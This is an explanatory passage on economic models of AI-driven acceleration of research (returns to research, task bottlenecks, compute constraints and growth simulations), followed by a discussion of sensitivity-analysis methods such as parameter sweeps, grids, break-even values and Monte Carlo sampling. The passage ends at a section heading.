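The final speed in this scenario depends heavily on the minimum time per turn. If each turn adds 10% to capability, capability can triple every year with a minimum of one month, or grow about 140-fold with a minimum of one week. Someone watching the first phase would see acceleration in both cases.

Growth can also accelerate forever without reaching a singularity. In another example from Ord, the monthly growth rate rises from 10% to 20% to 30% and keeps climbing in steps of 10 percentage points, while F approaches 1.

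### A simulation of software progress

In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Houlden combine feedback, limits and uncertain parameters in one simulation. It starts when an AI company can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast. The number of chips stays fixed, so all progress comes from better software. Each doubling of software quality takes more or less time than the one before:

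next doubling time = current doubling time × 2^(p × (1/r − 1))

As in the previous section, r is the return to research, and progress accelerates only if r is above 1. The parameter p is the number of times the pace of progress doubles when research labour doubles. It affects how quickly the pace changes, but not whether it rises or falls. With p at 0.3, each doubling takes about 3% less time than the last if r is 1.2, 14% less if r is 3.6, and 37% more if r is 0.4.

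Davidson and Houlden name three main parameters:

- The initial speed-up is how many times faster software improves at the start of the simulation than it did in 2020–2024. It ranges from 2 to 32, with a median of 8.
- The return to research ranges from 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2.
- The distance to the limits of software ranges from 6 to 16 factors of ten, with a median of 11. Since AI has recently gained about one factor of ten a year from software and chips together, this is 6 to 16 years of progress at the recent pace.

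They treat p as less important and give it a range of 0.15 to 0.6. The return to research, r, also falls by the same amount with each doubling, reaching zero when software hits its limits. If r starts at 1.2, it falls to 1 after a sixth of the possible doublings, and acceleration ends.

The simulation draws random values from these ranges many times, a method called Monte Carlo. For the distance to the limits, every value in the range is equally likely. The other three parameters have log-uniform distributions, which make equal ratios equally likely, so an initial speed-up between 2 and 4 is as likely as one between 16 and 32. The results are probabilities of fitting several years of AI progress, at the recent pace, into a much shorter time:

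| Amount of AI progress | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years' worth | 57% | 41% |
| At least 10 years' worth | 18% | 12% |

Davidson and Houlden advise readers to trust at most the first digit of their estimates, which gives probabilities of about 60% and 20% for progress within one year. They assume that software contributed half of recent progress, so achieving three years' worth of total progress from software alone requires six years' worth of software progress.

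The 60% is close to the probability that r starts above 1, which is 58% with their range, but the two figures measure different things. If software improved at a constant six times its recent pace for a year, AI would make three years' worth of progress in that year. A large part of the headline result therefore depends on the size of the initial speed-up.

The parameter estimates also involve many judgements. For r, Forethought starts from the estimate of 1.4 for image-recognition software mentioned earlier. Two upward adjustments raise it to 4, and three downward adjustments reduce it to 1.2. Several of these adjustments are larger than the gap between 1.2 and the threshold of 1.

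Davidson and Houlden also ran a version in which AI speeds up research gradually before it can do all of it. In that version, the probability of three years' worth of progress within a year was 59%, almost the same as before, but the probability of ten years' worth rose from 18% to 32%. They attribute the larger surges to this version's higher values of r and greater distance to the limits.

Critics have objected that the ranges are too narrow given how little anyone knows, especially about the limits of software. The estimate of those limits includes a guess that fundamental improvements could make a learning algorithm 3 to 30 times as efficient as the human brain's, and the critics asked why the figure couldn't be 300, or 3 million. Davidson agreed that the true uncertainty about the limits is much greater than the simulation allows, and that a wider range would make very dramatic surges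 more likely. But he argued that the estimates still reflect some evidence, because some of the possible gains are easier to gauge. For example, the brain seems to learn from very little data for its size.

Davidson then tested part of the objection by raising the upper estimate of how far software could improve beyond human learning from 10 to 16 orders of magnitude. The probability of three years' worth of progress within a year hardly changed, but the probability of ten years' worth rose from around 15% to around 25%. The chance that progress would initially accelerate stayed the same because the test did not change the starting value of r.

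### Fast progress below the threshold and slow progress above it

Fast growth is poor evidence of acceleration, as the previous section explained. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, reaches the same conclusion about AI progress. His model defines R as the strength of the feedback from AI to AI research divided by the rate at which further progress gets harder. Small gains in capability amplify themselves when R is above 1 and die away when it is below 1. Burtsev measures capability on a logarithmic scale, so if feedback were instant, R would be above 1 exactly when F was.

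More money, researchers or chips can speed up progress in this model without changing R. To see the effect of feedback alone, Burtsev keeps that baseline fixed and varies only the strength of the feedback. He places artificial general intelligence (AGI) halfway to the ceiling on capability and artificial superintelligence (ASI) 80% of the way there:

| Feedback | Is R ever above 1? | Years until AGI | Years from AGI to ASI |
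|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 24.0 | 72.0 |
| Weak | No | 21.4 | 52.8 |
| Moderate | Yes, slightly | 12.9 | 11.8 |
| Strong | Yes | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| Very strong | Yes | 4.5 | 0.45 |

Burtsev chose these feedback strengths to illustrate different kinds of path, and nobody has measured the real ones. He set the baseline so that, without feedback, AGI would arrive in 2050, roughly in line with expert surveys.

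Weak feedback never crosses the threshold, but it still makes ASI arrive about 22 years earlier. A more productive baseline can speed up progress much more, even without feedback. If the baseline were six times as productive, the path with no feedback would reach AGI in 4 years, although its progress would slow throughout. That is sooner than the path with very strong feedback reaches AGI at the original baseline.

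Progress above the threshold can also be slow. Suppose R is 1.1 and conditions stay as they are at the start of Burtsev's scenarios, where an improvement takes half a year to feed back into research. A small gain in capability would then amplify itself by only about 0.8% a year and take almost 90 years to double. With moderate feedback, R rises just above 1 and falls back below it well before AGI, so an observer could miss the period of self-amplification.

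A larger research effort would speed up the amplification, but only up to a limit set by the length of the development cycle. If R is 2 and the cycle takes half a year, a small gain can at most double every half-year, however many researchers or chips a company adds. Burtsev concludes that researchers can't tell from a steep rise in test scores whether AI progress is amplifying itself. They would have to measure how much each generation of AI speeds up work on the next, and how much harder that work has become.

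### Separating the direction from the date

In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) largely treat the direction and the dates separately. They base the direction on whether r is above 1 after full automation. They cite central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 from three areas of AI research, but the 90% ranges are wide: 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2. Two of the three ranges include values below 1, at which progress would slow down.

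Chan and colleagues calculate the speed separately, assuming that r stays at its estimated level and nothing else holds research back. Software quality takes 4.5 months to double at first, and each later doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. After about 17 months, progress is ten times as fast as at the start. If the same pattern continued without limit, a singularity would follow less than two months later, but they note that r must eventually fall below 1.

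The calculation uses averages that correspond to an r of about 1.4. Keeping their estimate of how quickly ideas get harder to find, but changing r, gives very different times for progress to become ten times as fast:

| r | Time until progress is ten times as fast |
|---|---|
| 1.9 | 9 months |
| 1.4 | 17 months |
| 1.2 | 31 months |
| 1.07 | 7 years |
| Below 1 | Never |

The first four rows have the same direction, and their values of r all lie within the published ranges. The estimates of r may also be too high for a period when the supply of chips is fixed. Chan and colleagues point out that the estimates come from years when computing power was growing rapidly, so some of the progress that researchers credit to better software may have depended on more chips.

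Chan and colleagues' definition of an intelligence explosion includes magnitude as well as direction, because it requires AI to compress years of advances into months or less. Self-sustaining acceleration is necessary for that, but it could be too slow. The paper's only calendar date is for an earlier step, when AI could automate research projects lasting several months. Extending METR's recent trend in the length of tasks that AI can complete suggests this could happen by mid-2028, though Chan and colleagues call the extrapolation tentative.

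## Bottlenecks: a temporary surge or sustained acceleration

An AI system that can finish a months-long research project may still need people to choose the project and chips to test the result. If people or chips are scarce, they limit progress however much AI labour there is. These bottlenecks can turn an acceleration into a temporary surge. How severe they are depends mainly on how well one task can substitute for another and on whether AI keeps taking over more tasks.

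### How tasks combine

Economists usually describe the combination of tasks with a constant-elasticity production function. Let r be the amount of work done on each task. If all tasks matter equally, the total is:

output = (average of r^ρ across tasks)^(1/ρ)

The substitution parameter ρ (rho) sets how well extra work on one task makes up for a shortage on another. Many papers instead use the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which equals 1/(1 − ρ). Suppose that there are two tasks, that output starts at 1, and that work on one of them becomes abundant:

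| ρ | σ | Output when work on one task rises 100-fold | Output when it rises without limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Infinite | 50.5 | Unlimited |
| 0 | 1 | 10 | Unlimited |
| −0.65 | 0.61 | 2.7 | 2.9 |
| −2.33 | 0.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

When ρ is 1, the tasks are perfect substitutes and output is a simple average. When ρ is 0, output is a geometric mean and can still grow without limit. Below 0, output always has a ceiling, so 0 is a threshold for ρ as 1 is for F.

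### Deriving the ceiling

Now suppose AI can do a share s of all tasks, AI labour is unlimited, and people do the remaining tasks. Workers are spread evenly at the start, with r = 1 on every task, so the labour composite (the combined output of all tasks) also starts at 1.

When ρ is negative, a huge number raised to the power ρ is almost zero, so the automated tasks add nothing to the average. Only the human tasks count, and the average becomes (1 − s) × r^ρ. If the workers whose tasks AI took over don't move to other tasks, r stays at 1 and the highest possible value of the composite is:

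ceiling without reallocation = (1 − s)^(1/ρ)

If those workers spread themselves evenly over the remaining tasks, r rises to 1/(1 − s). With half the tasks automated, for instance, each remaining task gets twice as many workers. Substituting this value of r gives a higher ceiling:

ceiling with reallocation = (1 − s)^((1 − ρ)/ρ)

With ρ at −0.65, the two formulas give these multiples of the starting level:

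| Share of tasks automated (s) | Without reallocation | With reallocation |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.7 | 2.5 |
| 50% | 2.9 | 5.8 |
| 90% | 35 | 345 |

Most of the gain can arrive long before AI labour is unlimited. With half the tasks automated and workers free to move, AI labour equal to 10 times the human workforce raises the composite to 4.3, and 100 times the workforce raises it to 5.4. Unlimited AI labour would raise it by less than another 10%.

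A large surge is possible for many values of ρ, but its size depends on ρ. If 90% of tasks are automated and workers can move to the remaining tasks, output can rise to at most 27 times its starting level when ρ is −2.33, and about 21,500 times when ρ is −0.3.

If s stops rising, the surge ends for any negative ρ. As the composite nears its ceiling, better AI adds less to research effort, so the core loop weakens towards zero. F then falls back to the strength of the direct loop, which historical evidence suggests is below 1.

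Acceleration can last only if s keeps rising towards 1. Each halving of the share of tasks left to humans multiplies the ceiling by the same factor, which is 5.8 when ρ is −0.65 and workers can move. Going from 98% to 99% automation therefore multiplies the ceiling by as much as automating the first 50% of tasks did.

### How fast the human share has to shrink

In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) calculates how fast s must rise in AI research if the numbers of human researchers and chips stay fixed. In this model, as technology improves, the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks but never reaches zero, and each chip provides more AI labour.

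Self-sustaining acceleration requires both automation and AI labour per chip to increase fast enough, and the slower of the two limits the acceleration. The tasks still done by humans hold research back unless they are automated too, but automating them without more AI labour per chip only spreads the same chips over more tasks. For example, if a lab has nine AI workers for each human, its research capacity can never exceed ten times that of the humans alone. With ρ at −0.65 and 90% of tasks automated, the remaining human tasks would cap capacity at 345 times that of the humans alone, but the lab wouldn't have nearly enough AI labour to approach that cap.

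Suppose, for example, that the direct loop has a strength of 0.5, that 1% more research effort speeds up discovery by 0.5%, and that ρ is −0.65. F then stays above 1 only if each doubling of technology more than doubles the AI labour that a given stock of chips provides and also cuts the human-only share by more than about 24%.

Tadepalli estimates the speed of automation from METR's data on the length of tasks that AI can complete, assuming that very long research tasks are rare but never disappear. The calibration uses a ρ of about −0.64. It expresses each improvement as a return to research, which must be above 1:

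- The return for automation is 3.45, with a 95% range of 0.60 to 8.22.
- The return for AI labour per chip is 1.07, with a 95% range of 0.45 to 2.52.

Both returns are high enough for sustained acceleration in 49% of the random draws, so the direction is uncertain even though both central estimates are above 1. The ranking of the two constraints has better support, since AI labour per chip is the tighter one in 80% of draws. Published estimates of how quickly AI labour per chip improves differ by a factor of ten. Acceleration is sustained in none of the fifth of draws with the slowest improvement, and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

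Under METR's measure, a task length is within AI's reach once AI succeeds half the time, so a lab might still need people for much of that work. The model also leaves out the chips researchers need for experiments and training, so the 49% does not account for a chip shortage.

### Growth spurts from improving only one part

AI could also surge because it speeds up only some parts of AI development. Cunningham and colleagues model this "growth spurt" with two processes that are both necessary for training. Their efficiencies are A1 and A2, their costs add up, and AI helps to improve only A2:

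1/A = 1/A1 + 1/A2

This equation describes the earlier example of training with two equally expensive kinds of computation, where overall efficiency could at most double. It has the same form as the production function with ρ = −1, and its ceiling is given by the formula for the case without reallocation. If the process that AI improves initially accounts for 90% of the total cost, overall efficiency can rise at most tenfold.

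The acceleration ends well before efficiency reaches that ceiling. Let c be the current share of costs that goes to the process AI is improving. A 1% rise in A2 raises overall efficiency by only c%, and c itself falls as that process gets cheaper. With A1 fixed, overall efficiency accelerates only if:

direct loop + (c × core loop) − (1 − c) > 1

Here the core loop is how strong the feedback through AI would be if A2 were the only process. Suppose the direct loop is 0.5, the core loop is 3 and c starts at 0.5. The left-hand side is then 0.5 + 1.5 − 0.5 = 1.5, and progress accelerates. But the sum is down to 1 once c falls to 0.375, when overall efficiency has improved by only 25%.

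The process that AI improves keeps accelerating after the overall acceleration has ended. In this example, A2 grows faster and faster until it reaches five times its starting level. Someone who tracked only that process would still see a powerful feedback loop.

Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to give the biggest boosts where results are easy to check, such as making trained models run more efficiently, and smaller ones in designing new model architectures. Progress would stall unless AI also began to speed up work on the bottleneck. If it did, the limit on progress would rise.

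### Weak links in the whole economy

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, apply similar reasoning to the US economy. They call tasks "weak links" when ρ is negative, because the scarcest task then limits total output. They set σ at 0.3, which makes ρ about −2.33 and the bottlenecks much stronger than in Tadepalli's model of AI research.

Jones and Tonetti draw part of their evidence from computers, whose share of business income has fallen from about 4.3% to 3.0% since 2000, even though computing power has grown enormously. This fits a negative ρ, which implies that an input's share of income falls as the input becomes more abundant. They also cite estimates of σ between capital and labour, mostly from 0.3 to 0.7. They treat these as upper limits for σ between tasks, because firms can also respond to prices by changing which tasks they automate.

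Their historical analysis supports the claim that s has to keep rising. They estimate that machines did about a third of tasks in American private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. If automation had stopped in 1950 while machines kept improving at the tasks they already did, the economy would have lost at least 87% of its later growth in total factor productivity, the part of growth that extra workers and machines don't explain. The loss is 57% with σ at 0.1 and 134% with σ at 0.5, which means productivity would have fallen in the second case.

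Software makes up about 2% of the American economy, and by one calculation, unlimited free software would raise output by less than 1%. Unlimited productivity in cognitive tasks that account for a third of output would raise it by less than 20%. With σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, at 0.75, the same change would multiply output by 3.4. These estimates are for an economy in which workers don't move to other tasks and better software doesn't speed up research.

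Jones and Tonetti then include both effects in a model where automation raises output, output funds research, and research leads to more automation. They run it with two sets of parameters. One continues the historical pattern of private business, where initially 1.7% of the remaining human tasks are automated each year. In the other, the whole economy behaves like the computer industry, where the initial rate is 4%.

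Growth accelerates for decades with both sets of parameters. With the private-business parameters, it rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075. With the computer-industry parameters, it starts at 4.2% and reaches 6.1% in 2030 and 9.6% in 2040. Income becomes infinite around 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. If some always do, growth eventually falls to 0.5% a year, the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume people improve at their work.

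The long-run outcome depends on whether AI ever does the last few tasks, but early data are almost no help in predicting this. Using the private-business parameters, Jones and Tonetti compare three futures: AI eventually does every task, it never does the last 3%, or the human share shrinks towards zero without reaching it. The three growth paths are indistinguishable for the next 75 years.

In the last of these futures, acceleration without population growth depends on whether Φ (phi), a measure of how strongly research, automation and investment reinforce one another, is above 1. The estimate of Φ is 2.06 with the computer-industry parameters and 0.95 with the private-business ones. The second value is so close to the threshold that a small error would greatly change the predicted growth rate. With the population growing by 1% a year, a Φ of 0.95 would lead to long-run growth of 19% a year,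 while a Φ of 0.90 would lead to 9%.

Jones and Tonetti also give a simple approximation for Φ:

Φ ≈ (human improvement + automation rate/(1 − σ)) / initial growth rate

With their values of 0.5% for human improvement, 0.3 for σ and 3% for initial growth, Φ passes 1 at an automation rate of 1.75% a year. They estimated the actual rate at 1.7% by asking ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list the tasks in each industry and judge which ones machines did in each decade. They call this a "heroic measurement", and it is too rough to distinguish 1.7% from 1.75%.

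They tested what happens if the true automation rate is half of ChatGPT's estimate. In private business, the minimum gap between the yearly improvement of machines and of people shrinks from 3.6 percentage points to 0.1. The acceleration is driven by machines improving much faster than people, and that claim therefore depends heavily on ChatGPT's estimate.

The numbers also changed between drafts. Marginal Revolution's *Past Automation and Future A.I* (2026), posted in February, quotes an abstract that gives a gap of at least 5 percentage points, while the March version gives at least 3. In July, Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) reported a growth rate of 13% by 2040 in the fastest scenario, compared with 9.6% in the March version. The blogger still considered this too slow and predicted at least 30%, expecting automation to come earlier than Jones allows.

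Charles Jones accepts that the speed of automation is decisive. He argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that growth will speed up only after AI removes the vast majority of weak links, which delays the large gains. For example, computers can invert matrices very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert.

### A singularity despite bottlenecks

Davidson and colleagues reach a far more dramatic result by following how progress spreads between fields. In their model, research and automation in one sector make research in other sectors more productive. A small invented example shows how their condition for acceleration, a dominant eigenvalue above 1, works:

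| | Effect of 1% better software | Effect of 1% better hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly addition to software | +0.7% | +0.4% |
| Yearly addition to hardware | +0.2% | +0.9% |

If software and hardware both improve by 1%, the yearly addition to each rises by 1.1%, so both growth rates increase. The dominant eigenvalue is 1.1. Neither field could sustain acceleration alone, because a 1% improvement in one field raises its own yearly addition by only 0.7% or 0.9%, depending on the field. If software stopped helping hardware research, the eigenvalue would drop to 0.9 and growth would eventually fade.

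Davidson and colleagues calibrate their simulation to recent trends in AI progress. It reaches a singularity within six years, with other sectors only 5% automated. Jones and Tonetti calculate that unlimited software would make the economy less than 1% richer. These results don't necessarily conflict, because Jones and Tonetti's calculation excludes any effect of software on research, which is the main source of growth in the simulation.

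The simulation also differs from Jones and Tonetti's growth model, where even the fastest run takes about 40 years to reach infinite income. Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if automation advances fast enough. Jones and Tonetti's model also has explosive growth once the weak links are gone, so the main disagreement is over how quickly it could happen.

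If AI takes over 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year, the human share halves in about 41 years. At 4% a year, it halves in about 17 years. Anyone who expects a singularity within six years while people are still essential for many tasks has to argue that automation will be much faster than it has been even in the computer industry. Recent AI progress may be a better guide than those historical rates, but the six-year simulation assumes full automation of software research and provides no evidence that it will happen.

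### Whether researchers can replace chips

Even if AI did all the thinking in AI research, a lab would still need chips to test ideas. Experiments could then limit progress the way human tasks do. If experiments made up half the cost of research, ρ were −0.65 and the number of chips were fixed, unlimited AI researchers could raise research effort to only 2.9 times its original level.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, ask what would happen if AI could fully replace human researchers while the supply of chips stayed fixed. The condition for explosive growth in algorithmic quality depends on σ between research labour and computing power:

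- If σ is above 1, the direct loop and the elasticity of discovery to research effort must add up to more than 1.
- If σ is below 1, the direct loop must be above 1 by itself.

Suppose the direct loop is 0.5 and the other elasticity is 0.6. In the long run, F would be 1.1 if σ were above 1 but only 0.5 if σ were below 1. Whitfill and Wu consider a direct loop above 1 fairly implausible, because human researchers alone could then have set off an explosion.

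They estimated σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of computing power and labs respond by using 2% more computing power per employee, σ is 2. The first version of their model uses this method directly and gives a σ of 2.58, so labs can easily substitute between computing power and employees.

The second version counts how many experiments a lab can run at close to the scale of its largest models. It divides the lab's research computing power by the amount the lab uses for training. The resulting estimate of σ is −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, extra researchers would be useless without extra experiments.

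Both versions use the same 27 yearly observations. One compares the price of computing power with the cost of researchers. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers, and labs shifted their spending towards it, which suggests that computing power and researchers are substitutes. The other version uses the price of a near-frontier experiment, which rose relative to the cost of researchers because models grew so quickly. Labs still spent a larger share of their budgets on computing power, as they would if researchers couldn't replace experiments.

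Whitfill and Wu call their robustness checks qualitatively similar to the main results. However, when they calculate the price of computing power differently, the first version gives a σ of 0.89, which is below the threshold of 1. The standard error is about 0.1, so the true value could easily be above 1. The direction is therefore uncertain even in the version that favours an explosion.

The data can't settle which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on research computing power, so they assumed it was always a third of training computing power, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant across all labs and years, and they warn that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, describe the findings as inconclusive.

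The size of the experiments researchers need could also change as AI improves. If researchers can predict how an idea will work at full scale from a test a thousandth of the size, the same chips allow a thousand times as many useful experiments. Whitfill and Wu keep this ability to predict from small tests fixed in their second version. If AI steadily improved it, the limit on research would keep rising without any new chips.

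## Methods of sensitivity analysis and what each can show

Whitfill and Wu's first estimate of σ crossed the threshold of 1 when they changed how they calculated the price of computing power. In a sensitivity analysis, a modeller looks for such reversals by changing the assumptions and recording which results change. Some methods miss reversals that others would find.

*Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False* (Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues, 2017) separates uncertainty analysis, which measures how uncertain a result is, from sensitivity analysis, which traces that uncertainty to particular inputs. Economists often use "sensitivity analysis" for both. Anyone checking a qualitative conclusion needs both to find out whether credible assumptions could reverse it and which assumptions those are.

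### An example with three factors

The condition for sustained acceleration derived earlier depends on a product of three factors. Suppose the direct loop is zero, so this product equals F. A modeller's best estimate of each factor is 1.2, but each could be as low as 0.8. The best estimates give F = 1.2 × 1.2 × 1.2 = 1.73, so growth keeps accelerating. If technology initially grows 3% a year, the singularity is 46 years away by the formula for T.

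These numbers are invented, but the arithmetic is simple enough to show what each method would report about the same model.

### One parameter at a time

The most common method requires only a baseline and a low or high value for each parameter. The modeller changes one parameter, runs the model, and restores the baseline before changing the next.

Lowering any one of the three factors to 0.8 reduces F to 1.15. The singularity is then 219 years away instead of 46, but growth still accelerates. A modeller who ran only these three cases would report that the date is very sensitive and the direction is robust. But lowering two factors together, which the modeller never tried, reduces F to 0.77, and growth fades. F initially exceeds 1 by 0.73, and the first reduction removes 0.58 of that, so the second only has to remove another 0.15 to stop growth from accelerating.

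Changing one parameter at a time misses a larger share of the possible combinations as the number of parameters grows, as Saltelli and Annoni argued with a geometric proof in *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis*. If the possible combinations of three parameters form a cube with the baseline at its centre, this method never reaches the corners, where several parameters are extreme together. All the runs lie within a sphere that just fits inside the cube and fills about half of its volume. With ten parameters, the equivalent sphere fills only 0.25% of the space.

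*Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (Wabenga Yango, 2026) models an economy with ordinary capital, AI capital and households that choose how many children to have. Better AI raises wages when the elasticity of substitution between labour and AI capital is at its baseline value of 2. As the elasticity is raised from 1.5 to 10, this effect shrinks, reaches zero at about 3.03 and then turns negative. Changing ordinary capital's share of production, or how long the improvement in AI lasts, does not reverse any of the signs.

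Better AI lowers wages when the elasticity is above a threshold equal to 1 divided by capital's share, which is 3.03 at the baseline share of 0.33. Raising the elasticity alone from 2 to 2.6 leaves it below 3.03, so wages still rise. Raising capital's share alone to 0.4 lowers the threshold to 2.5, which is still above the baseline elasticity of 2, so wages rise here too. With both changes, the elasticity of 2.6 is above the threshold of 2.5, and better AI lowers wages.

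Saltelli and colleagues note that when modellers change one parameter at a time, any change in the result must come from that parameter, and the model is less likely to crash. They add that crashes are also a reason to change several parameters together, because doing so usually exposes errors in the model.

### Scenarios and joint grids

A scenario changes several parameters together, as Jones and Tonetti did with their private-business and computer-industry parameters. In the three-factor example, a pessimistic scenario with every factor at 0.8 gives an F of 0.51, which shows the reversal that the previous method missed. The scenario doesn't show that two low factors would have been enough to cause the reversal.

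Scenarios can also miss reversals that lie between them. Suppose the three factors are 0.7, 1.8 and 1 in one scenario and 1.8, 0.7 and 1 in another. F is 1.26 in both. If the first two factors both took their low values, F would be 0.49. To catch such combinations, Saltelli, Guimarães Pereira and colleagues (2012), in *What do I make of your Latinorum?*, recommend running one analysis in which the choice of scenario is one of the inputs that vary.

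A joint grid covers the combinations systematically. With two possible values for each of the three factors, there are eight runs:

| Factors at 0.8 | Number of runs | F | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1.73 | Accelerates |
| One | 3 | 1.15 | Accelerates |
| Two | 3 | 0.77 | Fades |
| Three | 1 | 0.51 | Fades |

Growth accelerates in half of the runs, but this share depends on the modeller's choice of grid, so it doesn't imply a 50% chance of acceleration. A finer grid that adds 1.0 as a middle value produces 27 runs, of which only 10 (37%) have an F above 1.

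The number of runs in a grid also grows quickly as parameters are added. Testing three values for each of 20 parameters would require about 3.5 billion runs, so modellers usually include only a few parameters, and the choice of parameters can determine whether the conclusion looks robust.

In *Cheaper AI, More Informality?*, Montes-Rojas, Toledo and Rodriguez Repeti (2026) study a Latin American economy where half of the workers have informal jobs, without legal protection. They calculate how a 1% fall in the price of imported AI affects formal employment. In one test, they vary the returns to scale of informal businesses, which determine how much extra output these businesses get from extra workers. None of the results changes sign, and the effect on formal employment stays the same at the precision they report.

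That test shows little about the direction of the effect on formal employment, because it holds the elasticity of substitution between AI and formal workers at either 1.5 or 0.8. Cheaper AI reduces formal employment at 1.5 and raises it at 0.8. Returns to scale could pass the test simply because they barely affect the sign.

In a second, much more informative test, Montes-Rojas and colleagues vary the elasticity from 0.5 to 2 under three assumptions about how readily consumers switch between formal-sector goods and informal services. Under their baseline assumption, formal employment rises when the elasticity is below about 1.35 and falls when it is above. That threshold lies within the range they consider plausible, 0.8 to 1.6, so the model does not determine whether formal employment rises or falls. If consumers switch more readily, the threshold moves to about 1.88. At an elasticity of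 1.5, formal employment therefore falls under the baseline assumption but rises if consumers switch more readily.

The grid also showed that, in the full model, cheaper AI can lead firms to hire more formal workers even when AI is a moderately good substitute for them, because firms also expand and invest. Considering only a firm's demand for workers leaves out this expansion and would wrongly place the sign change at an elasticity of 1.

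### Break-even values

A modeller can solve for the break-even value at which a conclusion reverses, instead of trying values and looking at the result. Cunningham and colleagues' threshold of a 15% gain in research productivity is one such value.

In the three-factor example, F equals 1 when the product of the factors is 1. If only one factor is wrong, it has to fall to 1/(1.2 × 1.2) = 0.69. The break-even value is much closer to the best estimate when several factors are wrong together:

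| Factors that fall by equal amounts | Break-even value of each | Fall from 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0.69 | 42% |
| Two | 0.91 | 24% |
| Three | 1.00 | 17% |

Break-even analysis needs no probabilities, so readers with different evidence can use the same result. Readers who are confident that all three factors are above 1 can accept the direction even if they disagree about the exact values. But a single break-even value depends on the values the modeller chose for the other parameters, so it can make the conclusion look more secure than it is.

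Wabenga Yango's threshold of 3.03 assumes an elasticity of 1 between ordinary capital and the combination of labour and AI. In a more general version of the model, the threshold equals this elasticity divided by capital's share. It falls to 2.42 if the elasticity is 0.8 and rises to 3.64 if it is 1.2. The baseline result for wages holds as long as the elasticity is above about 0.67.

Wabenga Yango concludes that only an implausible elasticity between labour and AI could reverse the result, but acknowledges that the result holds at the baseline only if the second elasticity is in the upper part of its estimated range. If that elasticity were 0.5, the middle of the range that Jones and Tonetti cite for capital and labour, the threshold would be about 1.5, and better AI would reduce wages even at the baseline labour-AI elasticity of 2. The claim about wages is therefore less robust than it appears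 from a single threshold.

Some conclusions have no break-even value because they hold throughout a class of assumptions. Wabenga Yango proves that better AI raises the return on saving and longer lives lower it. The proof holds for any household preferences that meet a few general conditions, such as people saving more when they expect to live longer. Within those conditions, preferences change the size of both effects but not their signs. Computer runs could not establish this, because they can test only some of the preferences that the proof covers.

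### Random sampling

Monte Carlo sampling, which Davidson and Houlden used for software progress, requires a probability distribution for each parameter and an assumption about how the parameters vary together.

Suppose that the logarithm of each factor is normally distributed with mean ln 1.2 and standard deviation 0.2. Each factor then has a 95% chance of being between about 0.81 and 1.78. Because F is the product of the three factors, its logarithm is the sum of their logarithms, which has a mean of 3 × ln 1.2 ≈ 0.547. Growth accelerates if this sum is above 0.

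If the errors in the three factors are independent, they partly cancel, and the standard deviation of the sum is 0.2 × √3 = 0.346. Zero is then 1.58 standard deviations below the average, so F exceeds 1 with a probability of about 94%. If the errors are perfectly correlated, they don't cancel, and the standard deviation is 3 × 0.2 = 0.6. Zero is then 0.91 standard deviations below the average, and the probability drops to about 82%. The chance of a reversal roughly triples, although the estimate and the uncertainty for each factor are the same.

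Errors in economic models of AI may well be correlated, because feedback loops can share weaknesses, as Forethought warned about the loops in its own model. Finance offers an example of misjudged correlation. Before the 2008 crisis, banks priced bundles of mortgages with a formula that needed the correlation between defaults. Saltelli and colleagues report that analysts estimated it from a short period of rising house prices, when two mortgages rarely failed together. The formula became useless once house prices fell.

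Running the simulation more often does not correct a mistake like this. With 1,000 runs, the typical sampling error in the 94% is less than one percentage point, while the assumption about correlation changes the answer by 12 points. The centre and shape of the distributions can matter even more:

| Assumption about the three factors | Probability that F is above 1 |
|---|---|
| Centred on 1.2, independent errors | 94% |
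| Centred on 1.2, perfectly correlated errors | 82% |
| Any value from 0.8 to 1.2 equally likely, independent errors | 47% |

Every row uses the same equation. The share of runs in which growth accelerates is a probability only if the sampling distributions reflect justified beliefs about the parameters. If a modeller picked the range from 0.8 to 1.2 for convenience, the 47% figure reflects that choice and not the prospects for the economy. Even with justified distributions, the probability is conditional on the model's structure being correct.

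Modelers may be tempted to narrow the input ranges until the result looks firm. Saltelli and colleagues list this among the abuses that model auditors should look for, and they note that people with an interest in delay sometimes exaggerate the uncertainty instead.

Tom Davidson's 2023 simulations of AI takeoff are an early example of random sampling in this field. He said that the parameter distributions expressed his own beliefs. He thought that training AGI would most likely take around 10³⁶ computing operations with the algorithms of 2022. Under his distributions, AI had an 89% chance of automating the whole economy before 2100 and a 10% chance of doing so before 2030, with a median date of 2043.

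The speed of the transition was less uncertain than its date. The time between automating 20% of the economy and automating all of it had a median of 2.9 years and an 80% range from about 10 months to 12.5 years. The median dates for the two milestones, 2038 and 2043, are five years apart. This gap differs from the median duration because the run with the median date for one milestone need not have the median date for the other, so a modeller has to calculate each quantity within every run before finding its median.

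Davidson also published a run of the simulations with more aggressive assumptions, and a parameter-importance analysis, which compares how much each input affects the results. The simulated dates are now mainly of historical interest, since he chose his distributions before most of the recent progress in AI. Measuring importance is still useful, but an input can matter more for one result than for another.

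### Dividing up the variance

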